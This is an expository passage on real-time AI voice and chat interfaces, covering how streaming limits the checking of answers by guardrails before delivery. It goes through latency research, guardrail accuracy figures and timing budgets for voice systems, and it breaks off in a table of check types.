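# Real-Time AI Interfaces and the Problem of Checking Output Before Delivery

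## Real-time AI interfaces and the practice of checking before delivery

A real-time AI interface delivers an answer while the model is still producing it. Voice assistants, live translators and chatbots that print text word by word all work this way. This spares the user a wait, but it also means the user starts reading or hearing the answer before it is finished. That rules out a common safety method, which is to check the finished answer before delivering any of it.

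Suppose someone asks a voice assistant how to remove limescale from bathroom tiles. Its first sentence advises opening a window and wetting the tiles, and its second recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas. A checker that read the whole answer would probably catch this and block all of it. But the listener hears the first sentence before the second is complete, so the system can't block the whole answer. If it detects the problem mid-sentence, it can stop talking, but the listener is left with half an instruction. If it detects the problem a few seconds later, the listener has already heard everything.

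### How an answer comes out

A large language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given the user's prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step. The probability of a complete answer $y_1,\dots,y_T$ is therefore a product of many small choices:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

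So the bleach sentence is not lying ready in some hidden draft when the model produces the word "open". Nothing past the current token exists yet. And because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same harmless opening can lead to several different endings, only some of them dangerous. (Text models generally produce words faster than a voice can speak them, so part of an answer may exist before anyone hears it. A product that starts speaking promptly starts with very little in reserve.)

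*Streaming* means delivering output in parts, before all of it is ready. It can now start earlier in the model's work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it is still thinking or using tools, and then add further findings without another prompt. A reader may therefore see part of an answer before the model has finished working it out.

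### Guardrails and inspect-then-deliver

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also add *guardrails*, which are checks outside the main model that examine its input or output and can block or change it. Some guardrails are simple rules, such as a list of forbidden strings, and others are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a software framework for developers, runs such checks automatically at the pre-flight, input and output stages.

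User input is easier to check than streamed output. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a guardrail normally receives the user's complete message, whereas it receives a streamed answer as an incomplete text that keeps growing. Guardrail models such as LlamaGuard classify full texts, so they are most naturally used after generation has ended.

*Inspect-then-deliver* suits a checker of that kind. The model generates its complete answer out of the user's sight, the guardrail inspects it, and the system then releases it or blocks it, perhaps putting a refusal in its place. OpenAI's framework works this way by default, but developers can change a setting to stream output instead. *Streaming vs Blocking*, OpenAI's documentation for that setting, recommends the default for high-assurance and compliance-critical uses and promises "Complete safety - no unsafe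 content exposure". With streaming on, the user sees output immediately while the output guardrails run alongside it. OpenAI recommends this for low-risk applications where speed matters, and warns that violating content "may briefly appear before guardrails trigger".

The procedure guarantees that no word reaches the user until the whole answer has passed the check. For every answer that the check flags, the *exposure* (the amount of unsafe output that reaches the user before the system stops it) is therefore zero. The guardrail can also evaluate the second sentence together with the first, as the bathroom case required. But "complete safety" is too strong, because an answer that the check wrongly passes goes out in full, and a guardrail that looks for violent content will not catch a wrong train time. The user also has to wait longer, since the first word cannot appear until the model has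 produced the last one and the check has finished.

A middle course is to apply the same choice to small pieces of the answer. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, documentation for the company's guardrail software, describes a system that collects tokens into chunks and checks each chunk along with some of the text before it. By default, the system sends each chunk to the user before checking it, though a setting can reverse this order. If a chunk fails the check after delivery, the stream ends with an error message and the user keeps the text that has already arrived. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, checks output before delivering it by default.

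### How often the checks are wrong

None of these arrangements can work better than the guardrail inside it, and researchers measure guardrails in a few standard ways. *Recall* is the share of harmful outputs that the check flags, and the miss rate is the share it doesn't flag. A *false positive* is a harmless output that the check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. Researchers often combine precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high.

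Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, a guardrail that judges unfinished answers. Its largest version caught 95.1% of 813 harmful responses. On a separate set of harmless replies whose wording resembles unsafe requests, it wrongly flagged 4.5%. If both rates held for a service that gives 100,000 answers, 100 of them harmful, the guardrail would catch about 95 harmful answers, miss 5, and flag about 4,500 harmless ones. Its precision would be roughly 2%, so nearly all the answers it interrupted would be harmless.

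That calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, because the harmless replies in the test were deliberately tricky and the rate of one harmful answer in a thousand is invented. But even if the false positive rate fell to 0.1%, about half of all flags would still be mistakes at that rate of harm. When harm is rare, a check needs a very low false positive rate before its flags can be trusted, and in a spoken conversation users may hear every mistake.

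The $F_1$ scores also need careful reading. StreamGuard's score of 97.5 on the 813 harmful responses adds no information beyond its recall. That set contains no harmless responses, so every flag is correct and precision is automatically 100%. With $P=1$ and $R=0.951$, the formula gives $F_1=0.975$.

A more informative comparison in the same work uses six collections that test whether a guardrail can recognise harmful responses. The strongest guardrails that read the complete response averaged an $F_1$ of 83.6, and StreamGuard, which processed each response one token at a time, averaged 81.9. Even with the full text, guardrails make many errors on these tests, so checking before delivery was never fully reliable. The small gap between the two averages understates the loss from working with partial text, because the averages give credit for a flag whenever it comes. A guardrail that recognises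 the bleach advice only after the voice has finished giving it scores as well as one that recognises it in time.

### Three kinds of voice system

A voice system's design also affects what a guardrail can read and when. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes the three designs ChatGPT Voice has gone through, in order.

The original was a *cascaded voice system*, in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and another model read the reply aloud. OpenAI describes the result as slow and stilted, with information lost between the models. But the design is convenient for safety checks, because the user's words and the reply both exist as text between stages, where an ordinary text guardrail can check them before any sound comes out. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that intermediate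 outputs make errors easier to locate, provided that developers can observe the stages. They list the drawbacks as accumulating delay, errors that carry over from one stage to the next, and the loss of intonation and overlapping speech once everything becomes text.

Advanced Voice Mode, the second design, was a *turn-based voice model*, a single model that takes in and produces audio but waits for the user to stop speaking. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, handled speech this way in a single neural network. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives its average response time to audio as 320 milliseconds, about the pace of human conversation. The model inferred the end of a turn from silence, so a pause for thought or a passing noise could make it interrupt. A checker still gets a user's turn with a definite end, but it may not get a text version of the reply, because the model no longer writes the reply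 before speaking it. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since a model that works directly on sound can keep cues that a transcript loses, but its internal decisions are harder to see. Some designs, such as the research model Moshi, make those decisions partly visible by generating text alongside the audio.

GPT-Live, which OpenAI released on 8 July 2026, is a *full-duplex voice model*, one that listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* explains that "full-duplex" comes from telecommunications. Many times a second, the model decides whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. For harder questions it uses *delegation*, in which the fast conversational model hands the task to a slower, stronger one (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps talking meanwhile.

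In the other two designs, the guardrail could at least count on a complete question. With full duplex, the user can interrupt halfway through an answer with "and what if I add some bleach?", and the model may already be responding before the user finishes the sentence. Both the question and the answer may be incomplete when a check has to judge them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the company checks inputs and outputs as the conversation unfolds and intervenes during speech.

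OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that the version opened to outside developers in September supplies transcripts and the text of the model's replies, and can mark where turns end. Delegated work is even easier to inspect. In the announcement's sample code, the application waits for the back-end model's finished text before passing it to the voice model. A developer could run a conventional check on the whole answer at that point, but it would not cover what the voice model says on its own while waiting for that text.

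### How many people use them

In July 2026 OpenAI said that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week. That count covers "features like Voice and Dictation", and dictation only turns speech into a typed message, so an unknown number of those people never hear a spoken answer. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), published on 11 August, reports that 63% of the app's users now talk to it directly, which, taken at face value, is more than 630 million people. It also reports that one in five interactions with Gemini Live, the app's conversational mode, involves a live camera feed or a shared screen. The one-in-five figure is not a count of Gemini Live's users, and Search Engine Journal noted that Google also gave no usage figures for Search Live when that service expanded worldwide in March.

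Other published figures measure use less directly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported that more than 350 million shoppers had used Alexa for Shopping over twelve months, according to Retail Dive. That total covers the company's shopping assistant, the successor to Rufus, and doesn't show how many people speak to Alexa+, its general assistant. For live translation, the available figures count supported languages. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-Translate, released in May 2026, accepts more than 70 input languages and speaks 13, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches GPT-Realtime-2 for Live Voice AI and New Voice API Models*. It is much less clear how many people rely on such translation in phones, earbuds and meetings.

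Even by a conservative estimate, well over a hundred million people use spoken AI, and companies are working to increase that number. OpenAI regards its new models as a step towards making voice the primary way people interact with AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026). The full-duplex model also works over the telephone, where people may not have chosen to use an AI product. OpenAI reports that Yelp, the business-review company, uses the model to answer calls to restaurants about reservations and food orders.

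These services would stop feeling like conversations if they held back every answer until a guardrail had checked all of it. Developers have three remedies, which they can combine. Prevention does as much of the safety work as possible before the first word, through the model's training and checks on the request. Intervention uses the part of the answer generated so far to estimate how likely the answer is to do harm, and acts once that likelihood is too high. Graceful degradation moves the conversation to a safer, more limited service when a check fails or comes late.

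## Why people expect an immediate answer

Checking a whole answer before delivery makes the user wait, and how serious a drawback this is depends on how much people mind waiting. They do mind, but the evidence is more mixed than advertising for voice products suggests. The best argument for speed comes from how people talk to each other.

### The gap between speakers

*Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) used video recordings of natural conversation to time the gap between yes-or-no questions and their responses in ten languages, some spoken by small indigenous communities and some by many millions of people. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, an overview of later research, gives the average gap as 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second. Japanese speakers had the shortest average, 7 milliseconds, and Danish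 speakers the longest, 469. An average can be this close to zero because an answer that begins 100 milliseconds before the question ends counts as a gap of −100.

These figures slightly overstate how fast people reply. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, note that the coding counted nods and audible intakes of breath, so a response could begin before the first word, and that yes-or-no questions get faster replies than questions with "who" or "why". The average also varies with the language and the sample, though all of these averages are under a second. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Aboriginal Australian language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 milliseconds over 62 questions and answers, while *Human turn-taking development* cites a comparison of 24 languages that put the typical gap at 59 milliseconds.

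A gap of 200 milliseconds is too short for a person to hear the end of a question and then work out a reply. In laboratory tests, people need about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture and about 1,500 to start a simple sentence describing one. So a speaker who answers with one word after a 200-millisecond gap must have begun preparing it at least 400 milliseconds before the question ended, and a speaker who answers with a full sentence must have begun about 1.3 seconds before. In the telephone calls that Levinson and Torreira analysed, the average unbroken stretch of speech lasted only 1.68 seconds, so a listener may spend much of the other person's turn planning a reply.

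According to Levinson and Torreira, people usually reply too soon to be simply reacting to silence. Some consonants contain up to 180 milliseconds of silence, so a listener needs roughly 200 milliseconds to tell that the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two prepared replies takes another 350. The total is roughly 550 milliseconds, but in the recordings they review, 70% to 82% of changes of speaker happen within 500.

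A quiz experiment supports the same conclusion. Researchers recorded participants' brain activity during questions such as "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" and versions that put the "007" clue at the end. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue, even when a second or more of the question remained. They did not appear in the same way when participants only had to remember the questions.

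*Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* lists several caveats to the comparison with picture naming. One is that many turns in recorded conversation open with a filler or a small particle. A speaker can presumably say "well" without having planned the rest of the sentence, so some of the people who reply quickly may be stalling.

Voice developers have started to copy how people take turns in conversation. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) describes a system that predicts when the user will finish and starts preparing its reply early. This cut the average delay by 505 milliseconds but required 28.4% more speculative computation. As with full duplex, a guardrail can then check only part of the question.

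People also read meaning into a late reply. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome responses, and listeners know this. Levinson and Torreira quote a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question, "Probably not." If users treat a voice assistant the same way, a one-second pause for a safety check could sound like reluctance or doubt, though this is a guess because the findings concern conversations between people.

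### Where the two-second and ten-second rules come from

Computer designers had their own rules about delay long before computers could talk. In *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions* (1968), Robert Miller of IBM proposed time limits for seventeen kinds of exchange between a person and a terminal. A key press should produce a visible or audible effect within 0.1 seconds, and a routine request should get an acknowledgement within two seconds. Miller thought 15 seconds was reasonable for loading a program and a minute was tolerable.

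Miller based his two-second limit on short-term memory. Someone working on a problem has to keep the goal and the intermediate results in mind, and a wait makes them easier to forget. After finishing a step, the person has less to remember, so a delay does less harm. Miller called this sense of completion "closure" and advised designers to put any delay over two seconds after it. He also drew on conversation, where he thought a silence of more than four seconds became embarrassing unless the other person cleared their throat or grunted before answering.

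The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen later reduced such limits to three. On his site UX Tigers, he explains that a result at 0.1 seconds feels as though the user caused it directly. *Week 4*, a set of web-development course notes, quotes him as putting the limit at about one second for an uninterrupted flow of thought and ten seconds for keeping attention on the dialogue. Nielsen (2023) applied the same standards to AI tools in *The Need for Speed in AI*, arguing that the necessary response times are "dictated by the human brain, not technology".

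Neither Miller nor Nielsen had tested the limits. Dubuc (2018), then an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, traced the citations in *Magic numbers* and found that Nielsen had restated some of Miller's figures without new research, and that Miller had run no experiments. Dubuc is a bit hard on Miller, who does cite laboratory work on how people perceive short intervals. But none of that work shows that someone at a terminal does worse after a two-second wait than after a one-second wait. Miller called the figures "best calculated guesses" and asked for tests with practised users doing real work.

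Later experiments have tested parts of the scheme. In one that Dubuc describes, 20 students used a mouse while the researchers varied the delay. The smallest delay each student could detect ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds, with an average of 65, so the 0.1-second limit doesn't hold for everyone. The experiment didn't measure whether the delays bothered them. Better evidence of harm comes from a study of software for exploring data, in which an extra half-second per action led people to examine less of the data and make fewer or poorer observations. Small delays can therefore matter when a task consists of many quick actions, though a spoken question and answer is a different sort of task.

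### Slow characters in virtual reality

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on delay in spoken conversation. Fifty-four people at a university wore virtual-reality headsets and talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist. A language model wrote the replies live, and the software delayed each character's replies by 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. During the wait, a character either did nothing, showed a loading icon with a processing sound, or made a thinking gesture and said something like "Hmm, let's see...".

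With no filler, people rated 6.5 seconds worse than 1.5 on everything the researchers asked about: speed, engagement, overall impression, discomfort, competence and willingness to talk to the character again. Between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, only the rating of speed differed significantly. People noticed the extra two and a half seconds, but the experiment did not show that it lowered their opinion of the character in other ways. Afterwards, participants chose the characters they had liked most and least:

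| Delay before reply | Liked most | Liked least |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds | 31 | 9 |
| 4.0 seconds | 12 | 12 |
| 6.5 seconds | 11 | 33 |

If delay had made no difference, each cell would hold about 18 people. In the "liked most" column, the characters that took four seconds did hardly better than the slowest ones, which suggests that a four-second delay makes people like a character less. Nearly half the participants gave speed as the reason for choosing their favourite.

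The experiment can't show whether a reply after 0.3 seconds is better than one after 1.5, because the system couldn't reply in less than 1.5 seconds. *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites a preferred response time of around one second, which is slow for human conversation and leaves some time to check the output.

At delays of 4.0 and 6.5 seconds, spoken fillers made the reply seem quicker, even though participants were rating how soon the character began "responding meaningfully", wording the researchers chose so that "hmm" would not count as a reply. The fillers did not significantly improve the other five ratings, and the loading icon and sound did not significantly improve any. Still, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the spoken filler with a gesture as the option they would most like in future products, and they were more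 willing to use the slowest system if it had fillers.

What the system says during the wait also affects how people judge it. Maslych and colleagues cite earlier work in which a bare "uh" made a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, while fuller phrases such as "let me think" avoided that effect. Developers can also write and approve these fillers in advance, which gives a safety check time to run without exposing the user to anything unchecked. But a filler has to be true enough, because a voice that keeps saying it is thinking about a simple question will soon sound broken.

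### When a wait looks like thought

The most direct evidence against the rule that faster is better comes from a study of text chat. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 adults in the United States a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. About half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and the rest did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend. The first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the text then streamed at the same speed for everyone.

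The group that waited least rated the answers least thoughtful, at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 in the nine-second group and 6.11 in the twenty-second group. They also rated the answers less useful than the nine-second group did, at 6.19 compared with 6.44. The differences were small, and delay had no significant effect on trust or on how many prompts people sent. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 45% said it made little or no difference, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 14% suspected a technical problem, and only 7% described frustration or anxiety.

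The software started generating the answer at once and kept the text in memory until the assigned time had passed. The experiment therefore tested a *hold-back*, a deliberate delay between producing output and releasing it, which many people mistook for the AI thinking. Users might also accept a text product that spent the same seconds on a safety check, and might even see it as more thoughtful, though it would be more honest to tell them what the wait is for.

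This result may not apply to ordinary users or to spoken conversation. The researchers paid participants to complete the tasks, which gave them a reason to stay that an ordinary user doesn't have. Participants were also reading and writing at a computer, where a person can look back over the task during a pause, whereas someone on the telephone hears only silence. Boucsein, in *Forty Years of Research on System Response Times*, recalls advice from the late 1960s that a wait should be either short enough not to interrupt the work or long enough to do something else. A six-second pause in a spoken conversation is long enough to interrupt it but too short to do anything else.

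An explanation can change how people react to a wait. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a status line such as "Analyzing your request..." increased users' trust and made the system seem more transparent. But expectations about the task may matter more. In *While we wait*, an interview study of 11 users of AI image generators, people generally accepted the wait as part of making something, and some valued it, but they rarely noticed the progress indicators. Expectations probably also help explain why people tolerate reasoning models, which take longer to give a better answer. OpenAI now lets ChatGPT Voice users choose an instant response or one of two settings that allow more time for thinking.

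### What companies gain from speed

OpenAI's own comparisons show that people like the newest voice systems, but not how much of this is due to speed. Human raters had matched five-to-ten-minute conversations with GPT-Live and its turn-based predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode. They preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7% of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2%, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. The raters judged overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, flow and naturalness. OpenAI published no measurements of delay with the launch, and the new system also answers harder questions correctly far more often. The figures therefore reflect the whole experience and can't be used to estimate how an extra second of checking would affect preference. OpenAI also compared GPT-Live only with its own older product.

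For one customer, an improvement came from waiting for users to finish rather than from replying faster. Speak, a language-learning company, found that GPT-Live-1 gave learners more time to think before the tutor replied and cut interruptions by almost 80% compared with turn-based systems. Negi and colleagues also note that a system can reply quickly and still cut off someone who is hesitating, and that a low average delay can hide a few very long stalls.

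AI companies advertise speed. When OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers in September 2026, it advertised lower voice latency (the delay before a reply) and reported large improvements in turn-taking latency over its previous model for developers. Among its competitors, Google offers continuous conversation in Gemini Live, and Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weights full-duplex model, in January. If a company adds two seconds to every reply for safety, its users may try a faster competitor.

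Businesses that use AI to answer the telephone risk callers hanging up. Yelp reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" with GPT-Live-1, but gives no number and credits better accuracy as well as better turn-taking. New hardware may increase the pressure to answer immediately. Bloomberg has reported that OpenAI plans to start selling a smart speaker with no screen in early 2027. Such a device cannot show a status line during a check, so it has to speak, make a sound or stay silent.

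### Which waits people accept

People react badly to unexplained silence, within seconds if they are speaking with the system. The negative effect is clear by 6.5 seconds, but smaller and harder to measure at four. A spoken "let me check" makes the wait feel shorter. In text, many people accept a wait of nine or even twenty seconds if the task seems to need thought, though more of them suspect a fault when the wait is longest.

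None of these experiments shows that a voice assistant has to match the 200-millisecond response time of human conversation. A system that could reply in 300 milliseconds but spent another 500 on a check would answer in 800 milliseconds. That is within the one-second preference, but long enough to sound hesitant if listeners apply human standards. Users would probably forgive that delay at the start of a reply. Later pauses are riskier, and if Miller was right about closure, they should come after a complete step rather than mid-sentence.

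## How much time is left for checking

Most voice systems need more than 300 milliseconds to reply, and some take two seconds or more before the listener hears anything, so they have little time to spare for a check before they start speaking. But a text model writes an answer much faster than a voice can read it aloud, so a guardrail can also check the answer while the system is talking, as long as the text is written before it is spoken.

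### Before the first word

When the user of a cascaded voice system stops talking, the end of the sentence must still reach the server. A detector there determines whether the user has finished, while the speech recogniser completes its transcript. The language model then generates its first words, and a synthesiser turns them into sound, which is sent back and played.

In *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) timed these steps for voice agents that negotiate freight rates. They built two cascades with the open-source frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, and a third agent with GPT-Live. A program used 47 recordings to play the trucking company's side in 77 calls to each agent, and measured the wait at the listener's end.

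Two other works give rougher figures. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), on voice agents in health care, gives typical times for detection, recognition and synthesis, and a design target for the language model. The tutorial *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) works through a calculation for a cascade whose stages overlap.

| Step | Popoca Moran and colleagues, medians | *Clinical Scale*, budget | *Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents*, worked sum |
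|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding that the user has finished | 578 ms (LiveKit, usual case) | 150–300 ms, including recognition | – |
| Speech recognition | 231–237 ms, during the step above | – | 400 ms |
| First words from the language model | 680–687 ms | 500 ms | 300 ms (first sentence) |
| Speech synthesis | – | 100–200 ms | 200 ms |
| Transport of the audio | 188–637 ms | – | – |

The health-care budget adds up to between 750 and 1,000 milliseconds, and the tutorial's adds up to 900. Negi and colleagues report that the tutorial's cascade actually took 755 milliseconds. The freight agents were much slower. Even when they didn't need to call a tool, the median wait was 1.8 seconds with Pipecat and 2.1 seconds with LiveKit. So if the target is a reply within one second, the faster cascades leave between 0 and 250 milliseconds for a check, and the freight agents have missed the target before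 any check begins.

Some of that time is idle, though, because the recogniser almost always finished before the detector did. In a typical LiveKit reply, the complete transcript was ready about 340 milliseconds before the system signalled that the user had finished, and a guardrail could check the user's words in that gap without delaying the reply. In 31% of LiveKit's replies, the detector predicted that the speaker would continue and waited its maximum of 2.5 seconds. That is plenty of time for a check, but the wait is already a bad experience for the caller.

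GPT-Live has no such step, because OpenAI removed the turn detector from the audio path. It still wasn't clearly faster. Counting all replies, including those with tool calls, callers waited a median of 2.4 seconds for GPT-Live, 2.6 for Pipecat and 3.1 for LiveKit. By the model's own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer after 0.8 seconds, which matches the figure OpenAI publishes. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.4 seconds, went on the audio's passage through the network and OpenAI's service. In a separate test with one-line instructions and no tools, the model began its answer almost as the recording ended, yet the first sound arrived more than 1.2 seconds later. (OpenAI checks conversations as they unfold, so safety checks may account for part of this, but an outsider can't tell.)

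The 0.8 seconds in OpenAI's announcement therefore doesn't measure the caller's actual wait, so a developer can't conclude from it that 200 milliseconds remain for a check. The two frameworks' own latency reports also understated that wait, by 9% for Pipecat and 22% for LiveKit, mostly because they leave out transport. Some replies also take much longer than the average. With all three agents, the slowest 5% took more than 4.5 seconds, so a check that adds a second to every reply will push some waits past five seconds.

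The choice of model matters as much as the rest of the chain. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared, on the same hardware, a model that works directly on sound with a recogniser feeding a text model. In nine cases out of ten, the sound model produced its first token within about 40 milliseconds, and the recogniser and text model together within about 800. Among commercial systems, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Gemini 4 Live at 390 milliseconds to first audio on its high setting. That would leave 600 milliseconds for a check if the network added no delay.

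Longer questions and more reasoning both leave less time for checking. *TASTE2* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT Voice in March 2026, before GPT-Live, in which the reply began 1.1 seconds after a four-second question and 2.2 seconds after a one-minute question. GPT-Realtime-2, an OpenAI model for developers, takes 1.12 seconds to produce audio at minimal reasoning effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The extra reasoning takes 1.2 seconds, which is longer than most checks would take.

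### While the voice is talking

A model that writes 80 tokens a second, for example, needs 5 seconds to write an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words. If a guardrail has to inspect the whole answer before release, the user waits 5 seconds plus the time the check takes before getting the first word, which is much too long for a spoken conversation.

A voice reading at 150 words a minute needs 120 seconds for a 300-word answer. Suppose the system starts speaking at once, finishes generating the text after 5 seconds, and then checks the complete answer in the background in less than one second. The listener has heard at most 15 words by then, so the system can still withhold at least 285.

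Short answers behave differently, and most spoken answers are short. A reply of 30 words takes the same model half a second to write, so inspecting all of it first costs only half a second plus the check. The tutorial's cascade already collects a complete first sentence before sending it to the synthesiser. A fast guardrail placed at that point would add nothing but its own running time. (How much text a system should release at once is a separate design choice.)

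The useful quantity here is the *lead*, which is how far generation runs ahead of what the user has read or heard. Suppose that generation runs $g$ times faster than speech, and that the two start together. The voice reaches the words at position $x$ after $x$ seconds, but the model wrote them after $x/g$ seconds. The lead at that position is therefore

$$L(x)=x-\frac{x}{g}=x\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

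In the illustration $g$ is 120/5, or 24. Ten seconds into the answer, the guardrail has had the words for 9.6 seconds.

In practice, $g$ varies a lot with model size. Kavumba and colleagues measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and 99.2 for one with 70 billion. At the 3.3 tokens a second used in the spoken illustration, $g$ would be about 31 for the small model and 3 for the large one. Both models ran on ordinary research software, and a commercial service would probably run them faster.

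### How much the listener hears before the system stops

Three quantities determine the exposure. Let $d$ be the time from producing unsafe content to stopping it, $h$ the hold-back and $L$ the lead. Then

$$\text{exposure}=\max(0,\;d-h-L)$$

The result is in seconds of speech, counted from the start of the unsafe content. The formula assumes that the guardrail catches the content. If it never does, $d$ is infinite and the listener hears all of it.

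Suppose $d$ is half a second, $g=24$, and there is no hold-back. Unsafe words a quarter of a second into the answer have a lead of 0.24 seconds, so the listener hears about 0.26 seconds of them. At 0.52 seconds into the answer, the lead reaches half a second and the exposure falls to zero. The system always stops in time after that point, so only about the first half second of a two-minute answer is at risk.

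With $g=1$, the model produces each word just as the voice speaks it, so the lead is zero throughout and the listener hears half a second of unsafe content wherever it occurs. A hold-back of half a second would prevent this, but every reply would start half a second later.

For any $g$ above 1, the risky opening lasts $(d-h)/(1-1/g)$ seconds. With a $d$ of half a second, it lasts 0.52 seconds for the small Llama model and 0.75 for the large one. Once generation is a few times faster than speech, further speedups shorten the opening very little. Shortening $d$ helps much more, and the main difference is between a system with some lead and one with none.

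Is half a second a realistic value for $d$? A guardrail can decide very quickly. Kavumba and colleagues found that their classifiers decided faster than either Llama model could produce another token, so the model would produce no more text while the guardrail was deciding. Their method counts an answer as unsafe only after two unsafe predictions in a row, which adds the time of one token, or a tenth of a second for the large model.

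Stopping the sound takes longer. When Popoca Moran and colleagues had the trucking company interrupt, Pipecat fell silent after a median of 344 milliseconds, LiveKit after 878 and GPT-Live after 1,242. These times are only a rough guide because they include detecting the interruption, which a guardrail wouldn't need to do. LiveKit, for example, waits for half a second of speech before it reacts. The results suggest that half a second is an achievable but tight allowance for stopping the sound.

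Speech at 150 words a minute covers slightly more than one word in half a second and three words in 1.2 seconds. Even one word of exposure can be enough to cause harm, because in advice to mix bleach with vinegar, "vinegar" is the word that makes the sentence dangerous.

### Models with almost no lead

Moshi, a research model from the French laboratory Kyutai, is the best-documented example of a voice model with almost no lead. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes a full-duplex model that divides sound into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 a second. At each step the model takes in a frame of the user's speech and produces one text token and one frame of its own speech. It produces the text token first but pronounces it immediately, over the next few frames. Because speech needs only three or four text tokens a second, about 65% of the text positions hold padding instead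 of words.

This design made Moshi very responsive for its time, with a delay of 160 milliseconds in theory and about 200 in practice. It also means a guardrail checking Moshi's text receives each word at about the moment the listener starts to hear it.

A faster processor wouldn't let the system get ahead of the conversation, because each step needs the user's audio up to that point, even if the user is silent. According to *Context Spanning* (2026), an ordinary Moshi step takes 34.7 milliseconds, so the model is idle for about 45 of every 80 milliseconds. It could run more than twice as fast as speech if the audio were already available.

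A developer could use those 45 milliseconds to run a small classifier on the same machine. The classifier might check each new text token before the matching sound goes out, and could in principle cut off "vinegar" at its first syllable. So a model without a lead has time only for a quick check, and no check can examine the rest of the sentence because the model hasn't generated it yet.

Developers can also delay such a model's speech so that its text comes first. In a text-to-speech version of Moshi, Défossez and colleagues ran the audio two seconds behind the text. That works well for reading a script aloud, but in conversation it would add two seconds to every reply, just as a hold-back would.

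*FLM-Audio* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a full-duplex model that gains time for checking and still replies as quickly as Moshi. It writes each sentence without padding, at one token per frame, while the voice follows at its own pace. The text of a 20-token sentence is complete after 1.6 seconds, and the voice takes five to seven seconds to say it. A guardrail therefore has several seconds to check the second half of each sentence before it is spoken. But the model waits for the voice to finish before it starts the next sentence, so the text's lead drops to almost nothing each time. The user can also interrupt and make the remaining text irrelevant.

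Some models have no lead because they can barely generate speech as fast as it plays. MiniCPM-o 4.5 works in one-second blocks and has to turn each second of input into a second of speech before the next second arrives. *DuplexCadence* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) timed one such block at 1.17 seconds, so the voice was falling behind. Much of the delay came from a graphics processor waiting for instructions. Removing most of that waiting brought the average block time from 14% over the one-second limit to 2% under it, with identical output. That leaves only about 20 milliseconds in each second for anything else on that processor, including a guardrail.

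### Which checks fit

The table ranks five kinds of check by how long one decision takes. Only the classifier's time was measured directly. The others are estimates, explained below.

| Check | Time for one decision | Fits before the first word? | Fits with no lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Under a few milliseconds | Yes | Yes |
| Small classifier | 2.4–9.5 ms, plus any network time | Yes | Yes |
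| Second large model | About 0.7 s, or 2 s with reasoning | Only if the system is otherwise fast | No |
| Fact-check with one lookup | About 1.7 s or more | Rarely | No |
| Human review | More than a minute for 300 words | No | No |

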